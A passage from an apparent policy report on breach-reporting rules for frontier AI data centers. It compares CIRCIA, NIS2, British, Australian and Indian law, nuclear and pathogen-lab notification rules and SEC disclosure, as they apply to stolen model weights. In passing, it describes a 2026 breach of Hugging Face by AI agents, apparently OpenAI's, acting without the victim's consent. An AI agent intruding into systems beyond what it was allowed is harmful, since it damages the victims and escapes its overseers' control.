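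This example makes it less clear whether an operator would have to report an intruder in the management network. If the engineer removes the intruder before any weights are stolen, the operator could say the incident was quickly remediated. CISA could respond that access to the controls of thousands of servers is a substantial loss in itself. Under the proposal, the answer depends on the facts of each case. The proposal also encourages companies that are unsure to report anyway or ask CISA.

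The Hugging Face breach would have fit the definition fairly well. The definition does not depend on who or what carried out the attack, so it does not matter that the intruders were AI agents. The proposal excludes good-faith tests that a system's owner has requested, but Hugging Face had not asked OpenAI to test anything. If the rule had been in force in July 2026 and Hugging Face exceeded the size limit, the company would probably have had to report the breach to CISA within 72 hours.

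### From the first report to the last

The 72 hours begin when a company reasonably believes that a substantial incident has occurred, even if it does not know the cause. If a system has lost data and the company thinks someone may have broken in, it must report without waiting for investigators to rule out an accident. It need not report only if it knows for certain that nobody acted unlawfully. CISA argues that waiting for confirmation would keep the agency from warning other companies in time.

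A company that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was not substantial. For example, if a thief copied a developer's model weights and threatened to publish them unless the developer paid, the developer would have to report any payment. A company does not have to report a threat to disrupt a system if no disruption follows and it pays nothing.

The first report is long, although a company has to include only what it knows and what applies. It covers:

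- the affected systems, with technical details and physical locations
- when the intrusion began and when the company detected it
- the categories of information the intruder reached
- the flaws he exploited, down to the product version
- the company's defenses, and which of them detected or limited the attack
- the intruder's methods, with samples of any malicious software

The company must send a supplement promptly whenever it learns something substantially new or different, until it tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved.

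Such a report would contain much of what the next attacker would want to know. CISA has no inspectors at data centers to read the most sensitive details on site, so it can get them only by collecting them centrally. For a hospital or a water company, the benefit of comparing many attacks may justify collecting them. The case is weaker for a handful of frontier compute facilities, where a single report could describe the defenses around one of the most valuable models in the world.

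The company must also keep its evidence, including network logs, memory captures, forensic reports and the number of bytes transferred out, for at least two years after its last required report. But it need not create records it does not already have. An operator that never logged outgoing traffic would have little to preserve after a theft of model weights, and it would not have broken the rule. Requiring operators of frontier compute facilities to keep such logs would take a separate rule.

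### Enforcement and the limits of use protection

If CISA has reason to think a company has failed to report, it can send the company a request for information. If the company misses the deadline or gives an inadequate answer, CISA can issue a subpoena, though no sooner than 72 hours after serving the request. The Justice Department can ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and a company that defies the court can be punished for contempt. CISA can also refer a company to officials who decide whether it may keep receiving federal contracts.

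The proposal contains no fine for late reports. A company caught hiding a breach would mostly have to hand over the information it should have reported. But it would lose the protections that come with a proper report, and CISA could pass any information it subpoenaed to prosecutors and regulators. These consequences give companies a reason to report on time only if they expect the government to find out about the breach. The penalties for false statements are much harsher because lying to a federal agency is a crime.

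A company that reports properly gets strong protection. Its report is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Nobody can use the report, or material created only to prepare it, as evidence in court or before a regulator, and nobody can sue the company for filing it. Federal, state and local agencies may not use information "obtained solely" from the report to regulate the company. The government may still use the information to respond to threats and to prosecute crimes such as espionage and trade secret theft.

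The word "solely" may limit this protection. Cooley's *CISA Opens Notice and Comment Process on CIRCIA Draft Regulations*, a law firm's briefing, notes that many companies must report the same breach to several agencies. An agency that received its own report did not learn of the breach solely from CISA's copy, so the ban may not apply to it.

CIRCIA's ban on using incident reports to regulate the companies that file them affects how a legislature should write a facility license. The ban would not cover reports the operator made directly to the licensing authority, which could use them however the license allowed. It also would not apply if the authority expressly accepted CIRCIA reports in place of its own. In both cases, the operator would depend on the license to limit how the authority, the body with the most power over it, could use its reports.

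A company can also satisfy CIRCIA by reporting to another federal agency, if CISA has signed an agreement with that agency. The other agency's rules must require substantially similar information on a similar schedule, and the two agencies must have a way to share it. A licensing authority could seek such an agreement. But if the license required only a short first notice, to keep secrets out of government databases, that notice would probably contain too little information to qualify. The operator would also have to send CISA the long report.

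### The fight over who must report

CISA estimates that the proposal would cover about 316,000 entities, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The largest group covered under an industry criterion is about 72,000 defense contractors and subcontractors, which already report to the Pentagon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). Critics in industry and Congress think the proposal covers far too many entities. They object partly to the sector plans, many of which date from 2015 and were not written to decide whom the government should regulate.

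CISA defends the breadth by arguing that few events count as substantial and Congress left it little room to widen the definition of an incident, so it must cover many companies to get enough reports to spot trends. It also cites figures to support a size limit. Companies with more than 1,000 employees made up only about 0.1 percent of US employers in 2021, but they suffered 24 percent of the incidents in one of Verizon's yearly data breach reports and 41 percent in the next, counting only victims whose size Verizon knew. Large companies are probably better at noticing breaches, so the figures may exaggerate how much more often attackers strike them.

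The proposed rule's cost per company looks modest. CISA put the total at more than $2.6 billion for the public and private sectors, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024). That averages a little over $8,000 for each of 316,000 entities, including the government's own costs. The burden would vary widely, however, because most covered companies would only have to read the rule, while a company with a breach would have to report it during an emergency.

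In February 2026, CISA announced town halls on how to refine the scope and burden of the CIRCIA rule, but it did not reopen the formal comment period (Mondaq, *CISA Announces Town Halls Seeking Input On CIRCIA Implementation*, 2026). A gap in Department of Homeland Security funding delayed the meetings until June 15 to 18, when more than 1,200 people took part (Hunton, *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026*, 2026). Many written comments had already called for a narrower scope, clearer terms and better alignment with other federal rules (MeriTalk, *CISA Eyes September Date for Final Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*). At the end of September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into aligning the rule with existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident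 reporting*, 2026).

Under the 2024 text, a company with one AI data center and only private tenants would be covered only if it exceeded the size limit. If CISA responded to critics by dropping that limit and keeping the industry criteria, the rule could unintentionally exclude the company. Following IAPS's recommendation that the rule cover relevant AI data centers would then require a new criterion that names them.

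### NIS2 names data centers

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 lists data center services and cloud computing among its critical sectors. It generally applies to companies with at least 50 employees or with more than €10 million in both annual turnover and total assets. Member states had to write it into national law by October 17, 2024, and the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for missing the deadline.

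Companies report significant incidents in stages, either to a national incident response team or to another competent authority:

| Stage | Deadline | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Whether the company suspects a malicious act, and whether the incident could affect other countries |
| Incident notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | First assessment of severity and impact; technical traces of the attack, if available |
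| Final report | One month after the notification | Detailed description, likely cause, countermeasures |

If the incident is still going on after a month, the company sends a progress report then and a final report within a month after it has handled the incident. The authority must respond to an early warning, within 24 hours where possible, and advise on countermeasures if the company asks. This raises *b*, the first section's term for the operator's own benefit from reporting.

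The early warning suits a company in an emergency much better than CIRCIA's long first report, because the company can write it before it understands the attack. However, the reporting period may start somewhat later than under CIRCIA. Under the preamble to Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, which the Commission adopted to set detailed thresholds for digital companies, a company becomes aware of a significant incident once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" about it. That seems to demand more than CIRCIA's "reasonable belief", but under the preamble the company should also assess suspicious events promptly.

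The regulation then sets thresholds for each kind of service. For a data center company, an incident is significant if any of these things happens:

- a data center service becomes completely unavailable, for however short a time
- the availability of a service is limited for more than an hour
- a suspected malicious act compromises the integrity, confidentiality or authenticity of data related to the service
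- someone compromises physical access to the data center

The last threshold is rare in cyber law and valuable for an AI facility because it does not require proof that the intruder touched a machine. If guards find a stranger in the server hall, the operator must report it, and officials can investigate whether he planted something. Under the CIRCIA proposal, the operator would have to report only if it reasonably believed that he had done substantial harm to an information system. The European threshold is less useful against an employee who abuses a valid badge, since it is debatable whether he has compromised physical access.

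A silent copy of weights should fall under the third threshold, which sets no minimum amount of data. An operator could argue that a tenant's weights are not data "related to" the data center service, but that reading is strained because the tenant pays the operator to store and process such data. The regulation has another threshold, common to all the digital companies it covers, for incidents that could lead to the theft of trade secrets. That threshold clearly does not apply here, because it covers only the reporting company's own secrets and the weights belong to the tenant.

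NIS2 also does not clearly require an operator to warn a tenant whose model weights have been secretly copied. A company must, where appropriate, tell its customers about a significant incident that is likely to harm the provision of its services, but copying weights does not disrupt the service. The operator would still have to report the incident to the authority.

The second gap involves in-house data centers, which the directive's preamble excludes from the term "data centre service." An AI developer that trained models only in its own buildings might escape the data center rules, unless regulators treated it as a cloud provider because it sells access to its models. Heim and colleagues wanted to close this loophole.

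NIS2's penalties are heavier than CIRCIA's. For the larger companies in critical sectors, national law must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But reporting near misses is also voluntary under NIS2.

### Britain, Australia and India

British law currently follows an older model, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which apply to cloud companies but did not originally cover data centers as such. A cloud company must report an incident within 72 hours if it has a substantial impact on the company's service. This is the clearest example of a reporting law that can miss data theft, because copying data without slowing the service may not count as a substantial impact.

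The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would fill much of this gap. It covers data centers with a rated IT load of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the center only for itself. A frontier compute facility uses far more than that, so the bill would cover a developer's in-house facility that NIS2 might not. Operators would have to send a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. In its April 2025 policy statement, the government said it wanted reports of incidents that significantly affect confidentiality, even if the service keeps running. Under the bill, later regulations would set when most of these duties start.

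Australia already requires operators to report cyber incidents under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. An operator must report an incident within 12 hours if it has a significant impact on the availability of its facility. The deadline is 72 hours for other incidents that affect the facility's availability, integrity or reliability, or the confidentiality of the information stored there. The 72-hour deadline would apply if someone copied model weights without disrupting the facility. However, the act covers a data center only if it wholly or mainly serves government, or handles important data for other critical infrastructure. A facility that rented most of its chips to a private AI developer would probably not be covered.

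India's rules have the shortest deadline and the broadest scope. Directions issued in April 2022 by CERT-In, the national response team, require data centers and other companies to report listed incidents within six hours of noticing them. The list has 20 entries, including unauthorized access, data breaches and attacks on systems related to artificial intelligence. CERT-In later explained that the six-hour limit is meant mainly for severe incidents and for data breaches and leaks. The directions also require companies to keep logs of all their computer systems for 180 days, a duty that CIRCIA lacks.

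Suppose an operator realizes at noon on a Monday that someone has probably copied a tenant's model weights through its management network. India would require a report by 6 p.m. that day. The EU would require an early warning by noon on Tuesday and a notification by noon on Thursday. The proposed CIRCIA rule would also require a report by noon on Thursday, as would Australian law if it covered the facility. Current British regulations might not require a report at all.

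### What an AI facility could still keep quiet

The American proposal and the European rules differ most on events that come before a theft or leave no trace in the data:

| Event at the facility | CIRCIA, 2024 proposal | NIS2 and the 2024 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder copies weights through the operator's network | Operator reports | Operator reports |
| Intruder copies weights with a tenant's stolen password | Tenant reports, if covered; operator usually doesn't | Operator probably reports, if it knows |
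| Stranger enters the server hall and touches nothing | No report | Operator reports |
| Operator finds a backdoor in new equipment before anyone has used it | Probably no report | Probably voluntary |
| Customer uses a false identity to rent chips | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| Power failure with no attacker stops the service | No report | Operator reports |

The backdoor is perhaps the most serious omission, because other operators may have bought the same equipment. An operator that finds the backdoor would have suffered no actual harm and could stay silent. S. 4656 would require Pentagon suppliers to report such a discovery, but neither CIRCIA nor NIS2 clearly requires this.

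The false customer falls outside these laws because he has a valid account and pays his bills. He has not broken into anything, even if he is using the chips to get around export controls. The know-your-customer scheme that Egan and Heim proposed addresses this problem directly, and a breach-reporting rule is probably the wrong tool for it.

European authorities will receive reports of outages that have nothing to do with security, such as those caused by a power failure, because NIS2 is meant to keep services running as well as to protect data. A licensing authority that copied the European thresholds unchanged would have to separate these reports from the ones it needs.

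Even when a law requires a report of stolen weights, officials may not learn from the report how serious the theft is. The CIRCIA proposal requires the operator to report the category of information the intruder accessed and any known effect on national security. It does not require the operator to say which model the intruder took, what that model can do, or whether the intruder also got the software needed to run it. An operator often could not provide these details without its tenant's help. CISA would receive the report through the same web form that a hospital uses for a ransomware attack, and someone would have to recognize that "proprietary data" referred to one of the most capable AI models in existence.

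## How do licensed nuclear facilities report security events?

A company that holds a US nuclear license must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) after a security event. The deadline is 15 minutes, one hour, four hours or eight hours, and the regulations list the events that trigger each one. These rules are probably the best existing model for a reporting condition in a facility license, because they bind the operator of a particular site and cover attempts as well as successful attacks. But they were written mainly to protect buildings and materials, and are less suited to protecting data.

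### Four deadlines for physical events

The physical security rule covers power reactors, nuclear fuel processing plants and spent fuel stores, among others. The table lists the main events at these facilities, based on *Security Notifications, Reports, and Recordkeeping* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the rules. Similar deadlines apply to shipments.

| Deadline | Main events | What the NRC does after the call |
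|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | The company starts a security response to an actual or imminent attack; police or officials warn of a possible attack within 12 hours | Can ask for an open phone line; follows up promptly on site |
| 1 hour | Actual, attempted or threatened theft of nuclear material, serious damage, or tampering that interrupts a reactor's normal operation; a large quantity of explosives past the vehicle barrier; a warning of a possible attack more than 12 hours away | Can ask for an open phone line; evaluates a written report |
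| 4 hours | An unauthorized person or contraband enters a protected area, or someone attempts this; a guard's weapon goes missing there; tampering or a newly found weakness could defeat the site's defense plan | Can ask for an open phone line; evaluates a written report |
| 8 hours | A security system fails, the company does not compensate in time, and someone could get in unnoticed; tampering does not interrupt normal operation | Can ask for an open phone line; can follow up at the next routine inspection |

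The table's information on on-site and routine follow-up comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal to loosen its security rules.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023) replaced the one-hour deadline for all physical security reports with deadlines that depend on how serious the event is. The change gave companies more time in most cases but added a duty to report an actual or imminent attack.

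In the brief call required within 15 minutes, the company names the facility, describes the type of attack, and states whether it is imminent, in progress or over. The company may call the local police for help first. If the NRC wants an open line, the company can finish stabilizing the plant and organizing its defense before it assigns someone knowledgeable to the phone. The short call and these allowances largely answer the objection that reporting takes defenders away from their work, at least for the first notice.

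The company must then send a written report within 60 days of most calls. The report must cover the root cause, whether human error contributed, the corrective actions, whether the same equipment or procedure has failed before, and whether earlier repairs were insufficient. If the company learns something significant in the meantime, it must phone the NRC again.

Facilities record smaller problems in an event log. If a perimeter fence alarm fails and guards take up position there within the time the security plan allows, the company must log the failure within 24 hours. If the guards don't get there in time and an intruder could have entered undetected, the company must call the NRC within eight hours. According to the eCFR, the log is meant for tracking trends and preventing repeat failures. Companies must keep the entries for three years or until the license ends, whichever is later.

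The company must separately report suspicious activity, such as a drone that appears to be surveying the site or a stranger who asks employees about security. It has four hours to decide whether the activity is suspicious and report it, first to the local police, then to the FBI and then to the NRC. According to the regulation, planning for an attack usually goes through predictable stages, which give the authorities a chance to stop it.

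### The cyber deadlines that nobody has used

eCFR's *Cyber security event notifications* also sets deadlines for nuclear power plants to report cyberattacks. A plant must call within one hour if an attack has harmed its safety, security or emergency functions. It must call within four hours if an attack could have harmed them, or if the suspected attacker is someone with access to the plant's systems. It has eight hours to report signs that someone is gathering intelligence for a cyberattack, and 24 hours to record weaknesses in its cybersecurity program.

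The four-hour deadline covers many of the near misses that CIRCIA and NIS2 leave out. The one-hour deadline applies to attacks that disturb the plant's protected functions, so an intruder who only copied files would not trigger it. That attack might still be reportable within four hours if it could have disturbed a protected function, but a rule for AI facilities would need to list copying explicitly.

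Plants had to comply with these deadlines by May 2, 2016 (Federal Register, 2015), but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stated in June 2026 that no company had ever made a notification under them. Companies had instead used the older procedures for safety events and physical security events, so cyber events may have occurred without a cyber notification. The part of the nuclear system most relevant to a data center therefore offers no evidence on how companies behave when they have to report a cyberattack within an hour.

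One likely reason is that plant staff can rarely tell at first what kind of incident they are dealing with. A malfunctioning controller looks like a safety problem, and staff already have a number to call about those. The cyber rule lets a plant make a single report when both duties apply, as long as it indicates the cyber criteria. An AI license could avoid the problem by using one list and one phone number for all security events.

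### Why the rules list events

A nuclear guard who finds a stranger inside the fence doesn't have to know what the stranger wanted or how much radiation might have escaped, because unauthorized entry into a protected area is on the list of reportable events. By contrast, the CIRCIA proposal requires a company to decide whether a loss is "substantial," and the state AI laws require it to find out whether a theft of weights has injured anyone.

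This matters most in the first hour, when the company knows least and is most tempted to believe that nothing serious has happened. It also makes the duty easier to enforce, because an inspector can fairly easily establish whether a stranger got in and when the company called, but would find it much harder to show that the company judged a risk unreasonably.

The NRC also lets a company retract a report that it finds was wrong or unnecessary by phoning again and explaining why. If the company has not yet sent the written report, it does not have to send one. An employee who is unsure can therefore call before knowing all the facts, with little consequence for the company if the report turns out to be wrong.

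Companies must still use judgment when applying the list. For the most serious events, the one-hour deadline applies when there is "reason to believe" that someone has committed, attempted or threatened the act. The company must also decide whether a newly found weakness "could prevent" its defense plan from working. After the 2023 revision, companies objected to some definitions and deadlines and asked for exemptions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised three guidance documents in 2024, but it found that fixing other problems required changing the rules.

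A list of reportable events can also omit something important. The one-hour duty covers theft of several categories of nuclear material from a facility, but not theft of spent fuel, which the NRC now proposes to add. The omission may have mattered little in practice, because a thief would probably trigger another item on the list by entering the protected area. An AI license would need similar overlap between its items, since its drafters would have less experience of what can go wrong.

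### What the license adds to enforcement

A license holder that calls the NRC late about a security event violates the agency's regulations. The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC fine the company for each day the violation continues, and a willful violation can be a crime. The NRC can also revoke the license, though regulators rarely do so, for the reasons explained in the first section.

Inspectors' access to the site is probably more important in daily practice. The NRC stations inspectors at operating power plants, where they can compare the company's log with its calls. If the log describes a failure that the company should have phoned in but didn't, the entry is evidence against the company. A dishonest company could leave the entry out, but it would also have to silence the guards, technicians and contractors who knew about the failure.

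In 2000 the owner of Millstone 1, a closed reactor in Connecticut, found that it could not account for two spent fuel rods. They had disappeared from its records about 20 years earlier, and inspections since then had not revealed the problem. An investigation concluded that the rods had most likely gone to a disposal site for low-level waste by mistake. The license holder was responsible for knowing where they were, so the NRC imposed a fine of $288,000 in 2002, even though there was no sign that anyone had stolen the rods or been hurt.

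### What the public can see

The NRC posts many event notifications on its website, but it withholds details that would help an attacker. The main category of protected material is Safeguards Information, which is unclassified but describes how a facility defends itself. Only people with a need to know and a background check may see it. Under the rules in eCFR, the company must mark, store and send any written report containing it as Safeguards Information.

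These restrictions are looser in an emergency, when a caller may give the NRC Safeguards Information over an ordinary telephone to avoid delay. Classified information normally requires a secure line. If that line is down, the caller must still report by the deadline, but leave out the classified details and tell the NRC that the secure line is unavailable. The cyber rule is less clear, because one clause allows Safeguards Information on an ordinary line in an emergency and the next requires a secure line.

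The log partly addresses the worry about a central store of secrets, because entries about minor failures stay with the company, where inspectors can read them. A company may also split the record so that many employees can follow the repairs but only a few can see the weakness.

Secrecy can also keep the public from learning about safety failures. In March 2006, about 35 liters of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at Nuclear Fuel Services' fuel plant in Erwin, Tennessee. The company reported the spill, but the NRC was then withholding most of its documents about the plant on security grounds. The public learned of the spill only in 2007, from the NRC's annual report to Congress. Describing the leak would have given an attacker little help. A rule that keeps everything about a facility secret can therefore also shield the operator and the regulator from criticism.

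### What changed in 2026

The deadlines for physical and cyber events were still in force in the summer of 2026. A rule of March 30, 2026, created a licensing route for advanced reactors and extended the reporting duties to them without changing the deadlines for existing plants.

The June 2026 proposal would change more. President Trump had ordered the NRC in May 2025 to revise its regulations and reduce unnecessary burdens. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the proposed changes to reporting include these:

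- The separate cyber notifications would disappear. Companies would report a cyberattack as a safety or a security event, depending on the function it affected.
- Companies would no longer write a report after a 15-minute or an eight-hour call. The NRC argues that it would document the first kind of event itself on site, and could follow up the second at its next routine security inspection.
- Companies could destroy their reports and logs sooner, because the retention period would end at the earlier of two dates instead of the later.

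Merging the cyber reporting duty with the others makes sense because nobody has used it, but the plan may leave a gap. An attacker who is only studying a plant's network has not yet affected any function, so it is unclear which procedure would apply. The duty to report suspicious activity might cover this, but its examples mostly concern people and aircraft near the site.

Dropping the written report after an attack is reasonable only if the NRC has staff to send to the site. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* describes unusually high departures from the agency and a White House budget plan to cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced staff. A company's own written report would matter more to a regulator with such staff shortages.

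The reporting changes are a small part of a package that would also remove the minimum of ten armed responders at each plant and reduce the number of drills. The NRC expects the whole package to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the plan would let owners dramatically weaken their protection against terrorists to save money. The comment period closed on July 27, and the NRC plans to publish the final rule on January 12, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

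### Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

A second U.S. licensing system with a reporting duty covers laboratories that hold "select agents," such as anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and certain toxins. A laboratory must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture before possessing them. Registration works much like a license, since the agency inspects the laboratory and can suspend or revoke its permission.

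The reporting rule for laboratories is simpler than the nuclear one. It has no tiers because it covers only three kinds of event (theft, loss and release), and all of them are urgent. A laboratory that discovers a theft or loss must immediately notify the agency and the police, even if it later recovers the material or identifies the person responsible. It must also immediately notify the agency of a release, which means that the agent escaped its primary containment or that a worker was exposed. A written report on a standard form follows within seven calendar days.

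The best-known enforcement case involved Texas A&M University, where a laboratory worker became infected with *Brucella*, a bacterium on the list, in February 2006. The university did not report the infection until April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a watchdog group, had asked for its records. The CDC suspended all of the university's work with select agents that summer, and in 2008 the university paid a $1 million penalty. The agency was willing to stop a whole research program over missing reports, but it acted only after outsiders had revealed the infection.

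By law, the public cannot obtain an individual laboratory's notification of a theft, loss or release through a freedom-of-information request. The agencies publish yearly totals, which show outsiders how often such events happen without revealing which laboratory had a security weakness. However, publishing only totals also makes it hard to tell whether one laboratory has had many of these events.

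### Countable material and copyable weights

Nuclear rules can define theft by weight. A facility holds a "formula quantity," the amount that calls for the strictest protection, if it has at least 5,000 grams under this formula:

grams = U-235 + 2.5 × (U-233 + plutonium)

The first term counts only uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. Two kilograms of plutonium are therefore enough. Facilities also check their stocks by calculating an inventory difference:

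difference = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a thief takes one kilogram and measurement is perfect, the difference rises by one kilogram. Real measurements have errors, especially in plants that process powders and liquids, and these errors can hide a small theft. Even solid rods can disappear from the records for years, as happened at Millstone. Still, a careful enough count will reveal that stolen material is missing.

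For model weights, the same calculation gives zero even after someone steals a complete copy, because the original file is still in place and unchanged. A reporting duty that began only when an operator discovered a loss would therefore almost never apply. The operator has to count other things, such as the copies it authorized and the data that left the building.

Recovery also differs between nuclear material and model weights. The NRC requires a company that loses a shipment of the most sensitive nuclear material to call within an hour, and to call again when it finds the shipment. Officials can weigh the recovered material to confirm that all of it is back, but police who seize a disk of stolen weights can't know whether the thief made another copy. A report about stolen weights is therefore less useful for recovery and more useful for preparing for misuse and protecting other facilities.

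Pathogens are more like model weights than nuclear material is, because a thief can copy them. A worker can grow a new culture from a trace of the old one without removing a vial, so counting vials won't catch every theft. This is one reason the pathogen rules also restrict and record entry and require FBI checks of the people who work with the agents.

The NRC's regulations on classified information are its closest counterpart to a rule on weights, since anyone with access to either can copy it. Under the June 2026 proposal, a company would have one hour from discovery to report any actual or suspected loss or compromise of classified information, and 48 hours to follow up in writing. Suspicion would be enough to require a report, so the company would not need proof that a copy exists. A commercial model's weights are not normally classified, but a license could use the same trigger for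 them.

Most events that facilities must report within four or eight hours do not depend on missing material. Intrusion into a protected area, tampering with equipment and alarm failure would mean much the same at a data center, so an authority could adapt those items fairly directly. The theft items would need new definitions.

The analogy is also weak because frontier compute facilities are new. The United States has fewer than 100 operating power reactors, many of them more than 40 years old, and the NRC bases several of its 2026 relaxations on their long record. In its proposal, the NRC asked whether new license holders, who lack such a record, should get the same relief. Every frontier compute facility would also lack one. A facility's chips, cooling and network may also change within a year or two, while the NRC is still correcting definitions it adopted in 2023.

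An authority could partly solve this by fixing the deadlines in regulation and keeping the detailed list of events in license conditions that it reviews every year. It could also copy the NRC's requirement that a company call within four hours of finding a previously unrecognized weakness that could defeat its defenses, even if nobody who wrote the rules had thought of it.

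## What happens when breaches must be disclosed to the public?

Nuclear plants report to a regulator that can withhold sensitive details, but companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose serious cyberattacks to the public. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, has required them to announce such an attack within four business days of concluding that it is "material," which roughly means important to investors. They report it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing major events between regular reports. The rule applies to Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, which would be among the most likely holders of a facility license.

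### What counts as material?

The SEC's rule (2023) keeps the definition of "material" that courts already used in securities cases. An incident is material if it is substantially likely to matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding whether to buy, hold or sell, or if news of it would significantly change the "total mix" of available information. The SEC declined to set a dollar threshold because some serious harms are hard to quantify. Damage to a company's reputation, competitiveness or customer relationships can count, and so can the prospect of lawsuits. A company that is unsure whether an incident is material should decide in favor of investors.

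This test can miss a theft that matters a great deal to everyone else. Suppose someone steals a tenant's weights from an operator with $300 billion in annual revenue. If the weights cost $500 million to develop, which fits IAPS's estimate, that cost is less than 0.2 percent of the operator's annual revenue, and the tenant bears the loss anyway. The operator could reasonably call the theft immaterial unless it expected AI developers to take their business elsewhere.

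The tenant would find that harder to argue if the model was its main product. The SEC does not excuse a company from disclosing a breach just because its data was on someone else's machines. But it accepts that, depending on the facts, the host, the customer, both or neither may have to disclose.

The notice must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the company. The SEC had proposed that companies also state whether the incident was continuing, whether anyone had stolen data, and whether they had fixed the problem. It dropped all three requirements after companies objected that the details would help attackers. A company may also leave out technical information that would impede its response. If it doesn't yet have some of the required information, it must file an amendment within four business days of getting it.

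### When the four days begin

The deadline runs from when the company decides the incident is material, not from when it discovers the incident. The SEC reasoned that a company can rarely judge how important an attack is on the day it discovers it. By the time it can, it should have the facts the notice requires.

The drawback is that the company controls when the four days start. If it discovers a breach on a Monday and concludes three weeks later that the breach is material, its notice is due that Friday, 25 days after discovery. The proposed CIRCIA rule would have required a confidential report within 72 hours of the company reasonably believing that a breach had occurred.

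To limit stalling, companies must decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay." The SEC gives examples of unreasonable delay, such as putting off a board committee's meeting beyond the usual time or rewriting internal procedures to allow longer assessments. It also says a company may know enough to decide before its investigation ends, especially if the attack reached its "crown jewels" or someone copied large quantities of particularly important data. A developer whose best model was stolen would fit both descriptions.

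Even a loose deadline may be an improvement. Companies that disclosed breaches in 2021 took an average of 80 days to do so after discovery, with a median of 56, according to data the SEC cites from the research firm Audit Analytics.

### How the government can delay a notice

The Attorney General can let a company wait if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and a second can add up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a risk to national security can justify up to another 60 days, for a maximum of 120. After that, the SEC would have to grant an exemption.

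The Department of Justice's *Material Cybersecurity Incident Delay Determinations* (2023) explains that the danger must come from the disclosure, not from the incident. A company can ask for a delay in three situations:

- The attacker used a technique with no well-known remedy, such as a software flaw without a patch, and the notice could lead to more attacks.
- The attack mainly affected a system that holds sensitive government information, and the notice would expose the system or the information to further attack.
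- The company is repairing critical infrastructure or a critical system, and revealing that it knows about the attack would undermine the repair.

Government agencies can also recommend a delay, for example to protect a confidential source or an operation against the attackers. For an AI facility, an unpatched flaw in the remote controllers of thousands of servers would be a good reason to delay disclosure. The theft of a powerful model would not be enough by itself, because the thief already knows about it. But the government could ask for a delay if police were about to seize the servers holding the stolen copy.

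Companies must move quickly to use this exception. Asking for a delay doesn't extend the deadline, according to an SEC staff answer that PwC reproduces, so a company that gets no reply in time must disclose the incident. The Department of Justice therefore advises companies to contact the FBI as early as possible, even well before deciding whether the incident is material.

AT&T became the first company known to have received a delay. In April 2024 it learned that someone claimed to have stolen its records, and it later confirmed the theft of call and text records of nearly all its wireless customers from an outside cloud platform. The Justice Department approved a delay in May and another in June. AT&T disclosed the theft on July 12, twelve weeks after learning of the claim, and said it did not expect a material effect on its finances. Officials had still seen a risk to national security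 or public safety in announcing the breach, which shows how much the two standards can differ.

### What companies have filed

Before the rule, companies rarely used Form 8-K to report cyberattacks. The SEC found only 35 reports of material cyber incidents among the 71,505 forms filed in 2022. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed about 75 incident notices that roughly 50 companies filed in about the first year of the rule, which suggests a modest increase at most. Fewer than one in ten of the notices gave details of the material impact, which investors were supposed to get.

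Some companies filed under Item 1.05 before they had found anything material. Microsoft discovered on January 12, 2024, that hackers working for Russia had entered the email accounts of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. It filed a notice a week later, stating that the incident had not had a material impact and that it had not yet determined whether one was likely. In March it amended the notice to add that the hackers had used information from the emails to get into source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft disclosed the attack promptly, but investors who read only the first notice would have underestimated it.

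In May 2024 the head of the SEC's corporate finance division, Erik Gerding, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found to be material. For other incidents he suggested a different heading, such as Item 8.01, which companies use for voluntary announcements. Many companies followed his suggestion, so a count of Item 1.05 filings alone understates how many attacks companies disclose.

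Share prices usually fall a little when companies announce an attack. One study that the SEC cites found an average fall of 0.84 percent over three days relative to similar shares, or about $495 million per attack. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) found that share values fell by about 0.7 percent when companies disclosed attacks themselves and 3.6 percent when outsiders revealed them. They conclude that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks, although investors may also have been punishing the concealment. Both studies predate the rule.

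In November 2023 a ransomware gang called ALPHV, or BlackCat, tried to use the rule against a victim. It claimed to have stolen data from MeridianLink, which makes software for lenders, and complained to the SEC that the company had not disclosed the attack within four days. The complaint was wrong about the law, because companies did not have to comply until December 18 and the four days do not start with the attack. But the case shows that a public deadline gives extortionists another threat to make. That threat would be weaker if the duty were to report confidentially, and a gang that told a licensing authority its victim had not reported a breach would be helping the authority enforce that duty.

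### The campaign to repeal the rule

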